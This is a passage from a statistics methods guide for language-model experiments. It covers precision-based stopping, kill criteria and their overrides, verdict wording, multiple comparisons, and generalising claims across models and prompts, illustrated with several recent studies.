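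A narrow interval can be misleading when the estimated success rate is near zero, because a series of failures makes the estimate look precise until the first success. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the run continues for longer.

Pilditch tested the optstop package in nine settings, with yes-or-no, graded and continuous scores at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten responses per item. He ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

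The savings depend on how many responses were originally planned. Ten per item is a lot, and Pilditch expects leaner designs to save less. A 20-trial screen would save nothing, since a yes-or-no rate near 10% needs several hundred independent trials to reach an interval width of 5 percentage points. The nine settings did not test the caution about rates near zero, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined that rule separately. In a simulation of the model for yes-or-no scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so interval width is more useful for deciding when to stop than for judging how certain the result is.

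A precision rule is less likely to exaggerate an effect than a verdict rule. A researcher who stops at the first significant result stops when chance has pushed her estimate furthest from zero. If she stops when the interval reaches a given width, a large estimate doesn't in itself make stopping more likely. This is only partly true for yes-or-no data, because the width also depends on the count. After 20 trials, the exact 95% interval is 25 points wide if the behaviour appeared once and 35 points wide if it appeared three times. A rule that stopped at 30 points would end the first run and continue the second, so low estimates would be less likely to be corrected by further trials. *CELEUS* (2026) warns more generally that ordinary intervals can lose their stated coverage when their width decides when to stop, and replaces them with intervals built from e-values.

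A researcher deciding whether to keep working on a prompt needs only enough data to tell 10% from 30%, and a verdict rule lets her stop sooner. She should stop on precision if she wants to report how often the behaviour occurs or to support a null finding with a narrow margin.

### How two effects faded in the decompiled-code study

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* shows what can happen when a small study grows. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but the variable names are meaningless. Language models can replace them with sensible ones. Muhammad Asjad, the study's author, wanted to know whether a model works the names out from the code or recalls them from similar programs in its training data.

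Asjad gave the model three versions of each function. The first was the decompiler's output. The second had scrambled variable names, which removed both the information about which parts of the code referred to the same value and the hints about data types in the decompiler's names. The third removed only the type hints. If the model relied on the removed information, its new names should get worse. He scored how closely the new names matched the originals in meaning, on a scale where the useful range was about 0.17 to 0.20.

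Asjad's registered plan used five functions from each of two sets, one from textbooks and one he wrote after committing the plan. It required p < 0.05, but with five pairs the test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. He registered an extension to 12 functions per set, and then another to every function he had, 25 textbook and 20 new. He committed in advance to report a changed conclusion as prominently as a confirmed one, and printed the results for all three sample sizes side by side.

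| Contribution of type hints | 5 functions | 12 functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook set | +0.060 | +0.054 (p = 0.021) | −0.005 (p = 0.65) |
| New set | +0.049 | +0.031 (p = 0.034) | +0.019 (p = 0.12) |

If he had stopped at 12 functions, he could have reported that type hints help in both sets. With all the functions included, the effect shrank in one set and vanished in the textbook set, where the estimate changed sign. The final textbook interval runs from −0.052 to +0.039, so the change of sign does not suggest that type hints do harm. It does show how much the functions varied, since the last 13 textbook functions must have averaged about −0.06 to cancel the earlier result.

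Neither contrast was a primary hypothesis, and neither would have remained significant after correction for the six contrasts Asjad examined, even without a further correction for repeated looks. None of the six was significant in the final analysis. For the new set, removing all the information changed the score by +0.001, with an interval from −0.030 to +0.034. This result is informative because it excludes a loss of more than about a sixth of the useful range. Asjad still recorded the registered hypothesis as undecided because the original criterion had been impossible to meet.

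The variation among the first five functions also led him to overestimate how much the extension would help. He projected that 12 textbook functions would give a minimum detectable effect of 0.065, but the actual figure was 0.133 because the added functions varied more.

After Asjad lost the original files for the new set, he registered a repeat of that part and ran it on identical inputs. Every registered verdict was the same, but the minimum detectable effect with 12 functions rose from 0.039 to 0.056, and the significant result for type hints in the new set appeared only in the repeat. He therefore claims only that contributions above 0.056 are unlikely, although the full set gave a tighter figure of 0.047. This caution is reasonable because he had measured the tighter figure only once.

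The extensions cost about $1, and the whole study cost about $6. The number of suitable functions limited the study, so more calls on the same functions would not have helped much.

### What a legitimate extension needs

Asjad had a good reason for his extensions, they had a natural maximum, and he disclosed them fully. He did not correct for repeated looks at the data. This did no harm because he made no positive claim, but it would have mattered if he had claimed the effect at 12 functions.

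A researcher who may want to extend a run should write down four things before it starts.

- **A trigger.** In the running example, this is a count of three or four in the first 20 trials. A trigger can also depend on something other than the result, as when the fake-citation study added checkpoints because its power was too low. "If the result looks promising" is too vague, because nobody can calculate its error rate.
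- **A maximum.** She will run 20 more trials and then stop, even if the combined count is eight and one more occurrence would have reached the threshold.
- **A correction.** Here it is a combined threshold of nine instead of eight. With several looks it could be a group-sequential boundary or an e-value.
- **Disclosure.** She reports the count at each look, the rule, and any departure from it. "Nine in 40" means something different if she also looked at 25, 30 and 35.

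If she has no such plan and has already seen three in 20, she can report those trials as a pilot and run a fresh, registered screen of 20 that must succeed on its own. If new trials are too expensive for that, she can combine the batches and require nine in 40. That threshold keeps the false positive rate below 5% even if she would have extended after any non-significant count. This holds only if she stops at 40, and without a dated plan her readers have to trust her on that.

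## When should the report say killed, null or inconclusive?

Suppose each of the researcher's trials is a long, expensive agent episode, and the behaviour appears in none of the first five. The zero-event bound allows rates up to 45%, so she can't report a null finding, though she may still be right to stop.

### Stopping on weak evidence

Before the run, she thought there was a 30% chance that the new prompt raises the rate to 30%, and a 70% chance that it leaves the rate at 10%. The probability of five trials without an occurrence is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, at the higher rate and 0.9⁵, or 0.590, at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the effect is real is now

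0.3 × 0.168 / (0.3 × 0.168 + 0.7 × 0.590) = 0.109

or about 11%. Suppose that finding a real effect would be worth eight times the cost of the next stage. Continuing would then return 0.109 × 8, or 0.87 times what she spends, so on average she would lose money. Before the five trials the same calculation gave 2.4, so she was right to start.

The decision changes if the effect is worth more than 9.2 times the cost of the next stage, or if it is still worth eight times the cost but her prior probability was above about 33%.

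| Prior probability of a real effect | Probability after no occurrences in five | Value at which continuing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 33 times the cost |
| 20% | 7% | 15 times |
| 30% | 11% | 9.2 times |
| 40% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 50% | 22% | 4.5 times |

A colleague who started with a prior of 35% would therefore continue after seeing the same data, and neither would be making a statistical mistake. The researcher should write down her prior and her estimate of the value before the run, because afterwards she could justify either decision by adjusting them slightly.

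The calculation favours continuing, because it assumes that the next stage will always detect the effect if it is real. If the next stage is the comparison with 40 trials per arm, which has 63% power with the z-test, the effect has to be worth about 15 times the cost to justify continuing. She may also have better uses for the money. If the effect is worth ten times the cost, continuing returns 1.09 times what she spends, while an untested idea with a 30% prior returns 3 times.

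The argument for stopping early fails when trials are cheap. If 15 more responses cost a few cents, finding a real effect is probably worth thousands of times that, and she should finish the screen. Even when episodes are expensive, stopping if the behaviour doesn't appear in the first five would abandon a behaviour with a true rate of 30% about 17% of the time.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) uses a stricter rule for stopping. AI agents proposed 415 small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers on language processing, each with a registered threshold. Other models ran the experiments, then three language models reviewed each result and recommended a next step. If the evidence was inconclusive, the reviewers could recommend stopping only when something the whole question depended on had been credibly shown to fail. The instructions treated too few cases as a fault to repair, so after a result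 of none in five the reviewers would have had to recommend more trials. But Kanke told them to judge only by what the run showed, which left out the prior and the cost. That makes sense for comparing experiments by many agents, but a researcher who pays for the next stage needs to consider both.

Kanke's results also show why a report should state whether an experiment met its threshold separately from what the evidence shows. The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in 20% of those that met it. Four sets of agents tested the same idea, and the reviewers read all four results as support. Three sets had chosen a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had chosen 8 and failed. The reviewers' judgements all come from language models, and Kanke has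 no human judgements to compare them with.

### What each outcome allows her to write

The table applies to the 20-trial screen and uses exact two-sided 95% intervals to decide whether a result excludes the 30% rate.

| Registered outcome | Result of the screen | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Five or more | "The new prompt raises the rate above 10%." She adds the estimate and interval, because a success does not establish a rise of 20 points. |
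| Kill, smallest effect of interest excluded | None or one | "We stopped. In this model, the new prompt does not raise the rate by 20 points or more." |
| Kill, smallest effect of interest not excluded | Two, or an early stop after none in five | "We stopped under our registered rule. The data do not rule out a rise of 20 points." |
| Undecided | Three or four | "The screen was inconclusive." She adds the interval and the next step she registered. |
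| Void run | Any count, if a registered check failed | "The run did not test the hypothesis." |

If the behaviour appears twice, she should report both that she killed the idea and that the evidence was inconclusive. If she writes only "killed", many readers will assume she showed there was no effect.

Some recent studies label these cases separately. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which examines how language models handle intermediate values in arithmetic, labels a gain of 6.4 points "UNCLEAR" because the registered threshold was 8.25. It labels another test "unscorable" because a sanity check did no better than always giving the most common answer. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) labels an analysis "NOT EVALUABLE" because its held-out data could not support the planned statistic. A positive control had shown that the procedure could return a positive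 verdict, so the researchers could attribute the failure to the data.

A report should still give the estimate beside the label. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* gives its two main hypotheses the same verdict, "NOT_SUPPORTED". The verdicts alone don't show that, for the second hypothesis, both versions of the analysis found an effect in the same direction with p below 0.05, but only one reached the registered minimum size.

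### Zhou's stronger kind of kill

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Luca Zhou, 2026) uses "KILL" as a formal verdict and calls it "a stronger statement than a standard non-significant test result". If that were right, such a kill could count as a null finding.

The study concerns rare, extreme outputs. Two models can have the same average toxicity even if one occasionally produces far worse responses. The tail index measures how heavy the tail of the toxicity distribution is, and a higher value means that very extreme scores are more common. Zhou hypothesised that some pair of models would be practically equal in mean toxicity and in the average toxicity of their worst tenth of responses, yet differ in tail index by more than 0.10. Four open-weight models (six pairs) each completed 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify classifier scored the results.

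Zhou's protocol counts a pair only if it passes five gates.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal averages over the worst tenth | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold that marks the start of the tail |
| Fit | A standard distribution for tails fits those scores |
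| Stability | The tail index moves by less than 0.05 at nearby thresholds |

If a pair passes all five, it supports the hypothesis when the 95% intervals for the two tail indices do not overlap and the indices differ by more than 0.10. If no pair supports the hypothesis, the verdict is KILL.

A pilot showed why the sample-size gate matters. Zhou ran 2,000 prompts through one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without noise added to the input. The tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97 and the tail distribution fitted well, but only 100 scores in each condition were above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

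The gate correctly rejected the pilot. The protocol would have rejected it anyway, because the two intervals (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33) overlap. The 0.009 figure is also less reliable than it looks. Detoxify scores cannot exceed 1, and Zhou found that very toxic responses cluster just below that limit and distort the index. After he converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the difference was 0.079 at one threshold and 0.036 at another.

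For the main comparison, Zhou also moved the threshold from the top 5% of scores to the top 1%, where the tail distribution fitted all four models. Five of the six model pairs then failed the equivalence gates. The remaining pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped, so the verdict was KILL.

Zhou tested the pass rule on simulated data. With the planned sample, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, and the detection rate reached 80% at a difference of about 0.15. He considers this intended, because about half of all estimates will fall below the minimum when the true effect is exactly at the minimum. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid announcing differences that are too small, but more than half the time it kills an effect of the smallest size Zhou would publish. The kill is therefore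 weak evidence that no such effect exists.

The final comparison was weaker still, because the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300, below the protocol's minimum of 500. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, with 300 scores, the pass rule had only about a 6% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. The 95% interval for the observed difference runs from about −0.06 to +0.25, so it includes both zero and twice the minimum difference.

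Zhou reports some kills without testing the hypothesis. When he halves the tolerances for equal means and equal tails, no pair is admissible, but he still reports that the KILL stands. With a second scorer, which measures how improbable a judge model finds each response, the tail distribution fitted none of the models, and the protocol again returned KILL. Under the verdict table above, these runs are void. They may still justify stopping, because a measure that researchers can seldom apply is not very useful.

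Zhou changed the scale and threshold after seeing data, and argues that the negative verdict is conservative because each change made a positive result less likely. Those changes protect against a false success but make a false kill more likely.

Zhou also gives a more cautious reading, that the study detected no effect of the required size in the one available pair but did not show that no effect exists. This reading is right, and in the terms used here the hypothesis was killed on inconclusive evidence. Zhou already uses equivalence tests for the means, and passing the same test on the tail index would have supported a stronger kill. If the true difference were zero, he would need about 2,100 scores above the threshold from each model for an 80% chance of excluding a difference of 0.10. That means about 42,000 prompts per model if the threshold selects the top 5% of scores, or 210,000 if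 it selects the top 1%.

### Publishing the kills

Researchers can publish their failed criteria whether or not they have null findings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Howe, tries to predict when a small model will acquire an ability during training. Its "kill ledger" lists 11 failures in a table, with the part of the project and the cause for each.

It records three other full kills besides the lack of a forecaster that kept false alarms to 5%. Thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not transfer to another. A probe that had seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning failed on new runs because it had largely detected the experimenter's interventions rather than the approaching ability. No single training setting controlled the delay between the warning sign and the ability.

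The last kill led to a better forecast. Howe noticed in the existing runs that the warning sign appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, labelled this exploratory, and fixed a prediction before testing it at a new learning rate. All five new runs fell within the predicted range.

The ledger also includes criteria that Howe had chosen badly. He had planned to compare forecasters only by how well they ranked the runs, and on that measure a simple rule based on training loss tied with his early sign at a correlation of 0.977. But his sign gave a median warning of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss rule. He reported the registered comparison as a failure and added warning time as a second measure, so readers can see both the original result and why he added the second measure.

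The ledger would be more useful with an interval for each kill, since readers can't tell from the table which failures rule out a useful effect. Some of the causes are explanations that Howe found afterwards. The dated records are public, but only in his own repository.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a study of language models that predict the results of A/B tests, sets out to list every registered experiment, including successes and one still pending, so readers can compare the number of failures with the total. One of its "RED" verdicts is for a run in which a leak let candidates memorise identifiers from the data. "Void" would have been clearer, because the problem was with the run rather than the hypothesis.

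A ledger entry can be short. The entry for the researcher's screen could read, "The rule was to kill at two or fewer in 20. The result was two, with a 95% interval of 1% to 32%. We stopped, but we have not excluded a rise of 20 points."

### Overriding a kill criterion

One reason to keep to a kill criterion is Duke's point that people judge badly once they have invested in a project. Another is that overriding a kill raises the risk of a false success and can add little power. Suppose the researcher ignores every kill in her 20-trial screen and runs one fresh screen instead. If the prompt does nothing, her chance of a false success rises from 4.3% to 7.2%. If the true rate is 30%, her power rises only from 76% to 79%, because the first screen seldom kills a real effect of that size. She would also run the extra 20 trials for about two thirds of her useless prompts.

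Those figures assume that she repeats the screen once and changes nothing else. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that letting researchers change a test in response to the data raises the error rate by an unknown amount, because nobody knows how many other tests they would have accepted. The paper also acknowledges that a researcher who never departs from the plan will sometimes report an invalid test.

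A bug is the best reason for an override. *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model designed payment schemes for 20 simulated workers. An acceptable scheme had to pay every worker at least 3 units, or 60 in total, but the budget was 50, so no scheme could pass. The full experiment would have produced a success rate of zero, which readers could easily have taken as a finding about language models. A small trial run exposed the problem, and the researchers raised the budget to 100 before collecting any data.

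Chen and colleagues are stricter once data exist, and prohibit any change to criteria, thresholds or scoring, because a scoring error may have corrupted every result already collected. When another of their experiments crashed after 37 pairs of test cases, they extended the code to do what the registered plan already required, and published a check that readers can rerun to confirm that the fault had not affected those pairs. Their evidence is three repairs in their own research programme, and they admit that they chose the new parameter values by judgement.

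If the researcher finds a scoring bug after a kill, she should mark the run void and run 20 new trials. She can also rescore her stored responses with the corrected scorer, but she should report that count as exploratory because she already knows which way it has to move to reverse the kill.

She should also look for bugs that favoured her hypothesis. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a limit on output length cut off work mainly in one arm of a comparison, which produced a large false difference with a tiny p-value. The software reported no error. The researchers say they would have been less likely to notice the same fault in the other arm.

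A badly chosen threshold justifies overriding the verdict only if the fault does not depend on the result. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports one registered criterion as ill-posed because it compared shares of a quantity that was zero for the controls. That criterion would have been meaningless whatever the data showed. But if the researcher sees two occurrences and then decides that a 10-point rise would have interested her, the old verdict stands, and she can register a new study to look for a rise of that size.

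A change in cost is different, because a kill is a decision about spending. Suppose she stopped after none in five trials, and the price of an episode then halves. A real effect is now worth 16 times the cost of the next stage, above the break-even value of 9.2, so she should resume. The evidence hasn't changed, so she should still call the first five trials inconclusive.

Some researchers have kept to their rules even when that meant giving up results or data they could have used. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, the researchers found that one experiment had run to completion during an explicit halt. They permanently withdrew its attractive result as confirmatory evidence and repeated the experiment on an independent sample. The repeat succeeded, but they did not reinstate the first result. After its probe test failed, *Before the Choice* treated the test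 set as used up and did not use it to choose new methods.

### What an override must disclose

Researchers often depart from their preregistrations and often don't report it. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, cite a check of 27 preregistered psychology studies that found at least one departure in 93% of them. Of the studies with departures, 36% disclosed none of them. They also surveyed 34 journal editors, who said a disclosed departure would leave their opinion of a paper unchanged or slightly improve it, while an undisclosed one found during review would badly harm it. Only about a fifth of the editors they contacted took part, so editors interested in preregistration may be overrepresented.

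When the researcher overrides a kill criterion, she should report:

- the original criterion, word for word, and the verdict it gave
- her reason for the override, with the date she found it and whether she had already seen the result
- whether the same fault could have affected her other results, and how she checked
- what she changed, and the verdict under both the old and the new rule
- which data she collected after the change, since only those can support a new confirmatory claim

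*When the harness decides success* (2026) has a table that links every change to a dated record. One hypothesis in that paper lost its confirmatory status because the researchers had already seen the data. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) lists eight dated changes, including the removal of a kill clause before the researchers fixed the final plan. They had already seen some results when they drafted the kill thresholds, and they decline to call the plan preregistered.

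If she would have kept to the plan after a success, her override depended on the result, and she should disclose that too. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) develops corrected inference for analyses that researchers add only after the planned estimate crosses a significance cutoff. This kind of correction requires stating exactly what triggered the change, and "we revised the analysis" is not specific enough. For a 20-trial screen, it is easier to leave the kill on record and collect new data.

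## After a first result, should the claim be narrowed or the study widened?

Suppose the researcher finds the behaviour in four of 40 trials under the old prompt and 12 of 40 under the new one, a rise of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. She has tested one model and one new wording. She can limit her claim to that model and wording, or she can test ten more models and several new wordings to see how far the effect extends.

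Unlike extra trials in the same condition, each new model or wording has its own unknown rate, so it needs its own test. Each added test brings another chance of a false positive.

### The cost of ten more tests

Suppose the prompt has no effect in any of the ten new models. If she runs one independent test at the 5% level in each, she has a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. With five wordings in each model, she would run 50 tests and the chance would be 92%. The exact chance depends on the test. For ten comparisons with 40 trials per arm, it is about 46% with the z-test and 16% with Fisher's test.

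The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here. It keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but her power to detect a rise from 10% to 30% in a given model drops from 61% to 28%. To reach 80% power, she would need 105 trials per arm in every model instead of 62.

She can avoid the correction by registering the average rise across all ten models as her main outcome, because that requires only one test. A significant result would show that the prompt raises the average rate across this set, but not which models it affects.

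### Vaccaro's 2,430 tests of anchoring

People anchor when they let a number they have just seen pull their next estimate towards it. Vaccaro measured anchoring in language models under every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. A researcher could defend any of the resulting 2,430 specifications.

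The anchoring index is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if the estimate moves towards the anchor and negative if it moves away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could therefore choose specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models anchor. The range somewhat exaggerates the problem because each score has its own sampling error, so the highest and lowest of 2,430 would be far apart even if the true effect never varied. Several of the factors, such as the distance of the anchor, could also change the true effect, so different answers could be correct for different conditions. The problem arises when a paper reports only a few of the specifications and readers don't know about the rest.

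Reporting several models does not solve this if the researcher chooses them after seeing the results. Vaccaro calls the result an "illusion of robustness" and compares a study that commits to three models with one that tests six and reports the three that "worked". Ignoring ties, if a prompt does nothing, three models chosen in advance will all show some rise about one time in eight, while at least three of six will show a rise about two times in three.

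### Forking paths and hypotheses written afterwards

A researcher can have the same problem even if she runs only one test. Suppose the new prompt had produced ten clear cases of agreement and the old prompt four, which is not a significant difference, and the new prompt had also produced two responses that only half agree. The researcher decides to count half-agreement, which raises the new prompt's total to 12 and makes the result significant. If those two responses had come from the old prompt, she would probably not have counted them. Her choice depended on the data, so the 5% error rate no longer holds.

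Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. It doesn't require dishonesty, since each choice can seem reasonable when the researcher makes it. Experiments on models involve many such choices. Vaccaro's list includes retry policies, token limits, and whether an instruction goes in the system or user message.

Researchers can also write the hypothesis after seeing the results. Suppose the three largest rises among the ten new models all occur in small models. A researcher could then write an introduction predicting that small models give in more easily. But models differ in size, provider, release date, price and training method, so almost any three will have something in common. The prediction may be right, but it can't be tested with the same data that suggested it.

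### Two kinds of narrowing

Limiting a claim to the conditions tested is sound. The researcher chose her first model before she saw any results, so a claim about that model has the error rate she planned.

Now suppose her first model had given an inconclusive four against eight, and she then tried ten others. One of them, model G, gives four against 12. She could write, "In model G, the new wording raised the rate from 10% to 30%." That claim is as narrow as one about her original model would have been, but she picked model G because of its result. Even if the prompt did nothing in any of the 11 models, independent tests at the 5% level would give her at least one significant result 43% of the time. Readers can't tell from her sentence how she chose model G, so she has to report all 11 results, and she needs fresh trials to make a claim about model G alone.

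If a researcher gets a non-significant result for one model, then sorts the false statements she tested by topic and reports only the topic that reached significance, she has selected that subgroup because of its result. She can legitimately analyse topics if she names them in advance and corrects for the number she tests.

Her results also don't support the claim that the prompt works in model G but not in her first model. Only the rise in model G was significant, but she has no good evidence that the two models differ. The rises were 20 points in model G and 10 points in her first model, so the estimated difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +33.

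### How to word a narrow claim

For the success in her original model, she could write:

> In model M (exact version and dates), the new wording raised agreement with false general-knowledge statements from 4 in 40 to 12 in 40, or by 20 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 37). We tested no other models or new wordings.

If both prompts had produced four cases, she could write:

> In model M (exact version and dates), the new wording did not raise agreement with false general-knowledge statements by 20 points or more (4 in 40 under each prompt; 95% interval for the change −14 to +14 points). We tested no other model and no other new wording.

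A null finding needs stated limits as much as a positive one does. If a researcher writes "This wording does not affect language models", she is making a claim about every model, including those she has never tested.

Both sentences still generalise a little, from 40 statements to others of the same kind. That is reasonable if she used 40 different statements and chose them without regard to the model's answers.

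In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose that every empirical paper in psychology include a statement identifying the people, materials and situations to which the authors expect the finding to apply, and justifying that expectation. The methods section already describes the sample, but authors usually care about some larger group, and readers tend to assume the largest one possible. Simons and colleagues accept both direct evidence and theory as grounds for a broader claim, but they would treat a claim based only on theory as not yet supported.

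They ask a researcher to name only the known limits and the factors that experts would suspect, and then to say that she has no reason to expect others. In the running example, she might suspect that the effect depends on how the provider trained the model and on whether the conversation has one turn or many, but she has no reason to think that it depends on the day of the week.

Such a statement makes her paper less striking, and Simons and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may find it less interesting. It also protects her if someone later finds no effect in another model. That result would mark a boundary of the effect rather than a failed replication, because she never claimed the effect would occur there.

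### Models and prompts as samples

Psychologists often test a few stimuli and describe their findings as though they held for stimuli in general. In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that their statistics do not support such claims, because the usual analysis treats the stimuli tested as the only ones of interest. To generalise beyond those stimuli, researchers have to treat them as a sample and include the variation between them in the margin of error. The same argument applies to the models and prompts in AI experiments.

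Suppose the true rise averages 20 points across models, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table gives the approximate margin of error on either side of the estimate.

| Design | Total trials | Margin for the models tested | Margin for models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 40 trials per arm | 80 | 17 points | 34 points |
| One model, 400 trials per arm | 800 | 5 points | 30 points |
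| Ten models, 40 trials per arm in each | 800 | 5 points | 11 points |

With 800 trials, her estimate for the models she tested is equally precise however she divides the trials among them. Her estimate for models in general is far more precise if she spreads the trials over ten models, and adding trials to one model hardly improves it. The calculation assumes she already knows the standard deviation of 15, which she could not learn from one model. If she had to estimate it from the same ten models, the last margin would be about 12.

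These figures also depend on her ten models being a random sample, which is hard to defend. Several may come from one provider or share training data, and nobody can sample models that do not exist yet. In *There is no generalizability crisis*, Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) similarly argue, against Yarkoni, that researchers cannot sample from the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept because they cannot define that set. This is a good reason to distrust a precise margin for "models in general", but it does not justify a broad claim based on a single model. A researcher can still define a smaller population, such as the current flagship models of four named providers, and test every model in it.

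*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), another reply to Yarkoni, argues that generality comes from a theory of what the cases have in common rather than from seeing an effect in many settings. This suggests choosing new conditions by what they would test. If the researcher thinks the new wording works because it makes the user seem more expert, the effect should also appear with other wordings that suggest expertise, and be absent with a wording of the same length and tone that doesn't. She could learn more from two or three such conditions than from ten models picked because they were available. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) is more optimistic than Yarkoni and recommends extending claims in small steps and by meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies.

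### The case for widening

A narrow claim may be accurate but of little use. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes a hypothetical brain-imaging paper whose title says that a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Almost every researcher would prefer a title about nouns and verbs, because nobody cares about those six words for their own sake. Similarly, few readers care how one version of one model responds to one wording.

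A real effect can also be specific to one model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed people had written, was AI-generated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly labelled 13 as AI-generated when it received them in batches of ten, but none when it received them one at a time. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two days later, labelled none as AI-generated in either format. A researcher who tested only Sonnet would have had strong evidence of a batching effect, but no way to tell from it that the effect was absent in another model.

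Providers also replace models quickly. The study covers 20 models from four providers, released in less than ten months. A claim about one version may be out of date before the paper appears, and if the provider withdraws the model, nobody can check the claim.

Runs are often cheap and quick, which makes it easy to widen the study properly, with a second experiment on fresh data. A researcher who can test ten more models in an afternoon may think it unreasonable to stop at one, and she can include the others in that second experiment.

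### A second registered study

The researcher can use the first study, and any informal tests on other models, to decide what to test next. She then registers a list of models and wordings, collects new responses, and reports every result. Her registration should mention the informal tests, which belong under pilot history in Vaccaro's template. *Before the Choice* tested its follow-up question on new data in the same way.

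A researcher who widens a study to new models should include the original model. *Research Into Evidence-Based Psychological Interventions Needs a Stronger Focus on Replicability* recommends first repeating the original experiment to check that the effect exists, and only then changing important features to find its limits. If she tested only new models and found no effect, she couldn't tell whether the effect was specific to the first model or had never been real. When runs are cheap, she can do both steps in one study.

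| Original model, fresh trials | New model | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | The effect occurs in both models. |
| Rise | Null finding | The effect is real, but the new model does not show a rise as large as 20 points. |
| Null finding | Rise | The first result was probably a false positive or an overestimate. The effect in the new model still counts, because she registered that test. |
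| Null finding | Null finding | The first result was probably a false positive or an overestimate, and she has no support for a wider claim. |

If either result is merely inconclusive, none of these rows applies.

The first estimate is probably too large. If she plans for her smallest effect of interest instead, she again needs 62 trials per arm for 80% power in each model, or 744 trials in total for the original and five new models.

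She also has to decide how to combine the results from the new models. If success requires a significant rise in all five, her power is only 33% even when the prompt raises the rate from 10% to 30% in every one. If she tests their average, she can detect an average rise of about 8 percentage points. Vaccaro suggests registering the rule for combining results along with the list of models, and mentions pooling and a worst-case summary as options. The average is suitable for claiming that the prompt tends to work, but she needs the worst case to claim that no model is immune.

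### Preregistering for a model that does not exist

Even with a public registry, a researcher could have already tried the experiment in private. Thomas and colleagues address this by making the confirmatory run impossible until after registration. The researcher finishes her procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released after registration.

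This was designed for studies that use models as instruments, for example to label text. A researcher running such a study can keep changing the prompt or settings until the labels support the desired conclusion, which is a form of p-hacking. The experiment tested whether configurations that had produced a false result in one model would do so again in the next.

In the first task, the one with the peer reviews, the true share of AI-generated reviews was presumably zero, so they counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% as AI-generated. In the second task, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a configuration counted as a hack if it chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They tried 11 configurations, including slanted instructions, worked examples and different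 temperatures.

| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Their own preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

They registered their own plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. The seven hacks in the last row had worked on the model before it.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because many of the hacks probably worked by luck. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results for the diaries, 44 of 184 valid runs crossed the threshold, so a configuration picked at random would have failed about 76% of the time. Configurations that had worked on the previous model failed 73% of the time, so choosing one of them gave the researcher almost no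 advantage on the next model. The protocol should achieve this, but the study does not show that the protocol would defeat a hack that works for a systematic reason.

The threshold was also lenient. Thomas and colleagues calculated that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two of the 184 runs reached. Waiting for a new model removes the advantage gained by searching, but the test on that model still needs a proper significance level.

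Some of the peer-review hacks were more persistent. Only 12% of all valid runs crossed that threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over, though that is only six cases. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher strategically choosing the most promising configuration, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when the models came from a single provider, though those samples were small.

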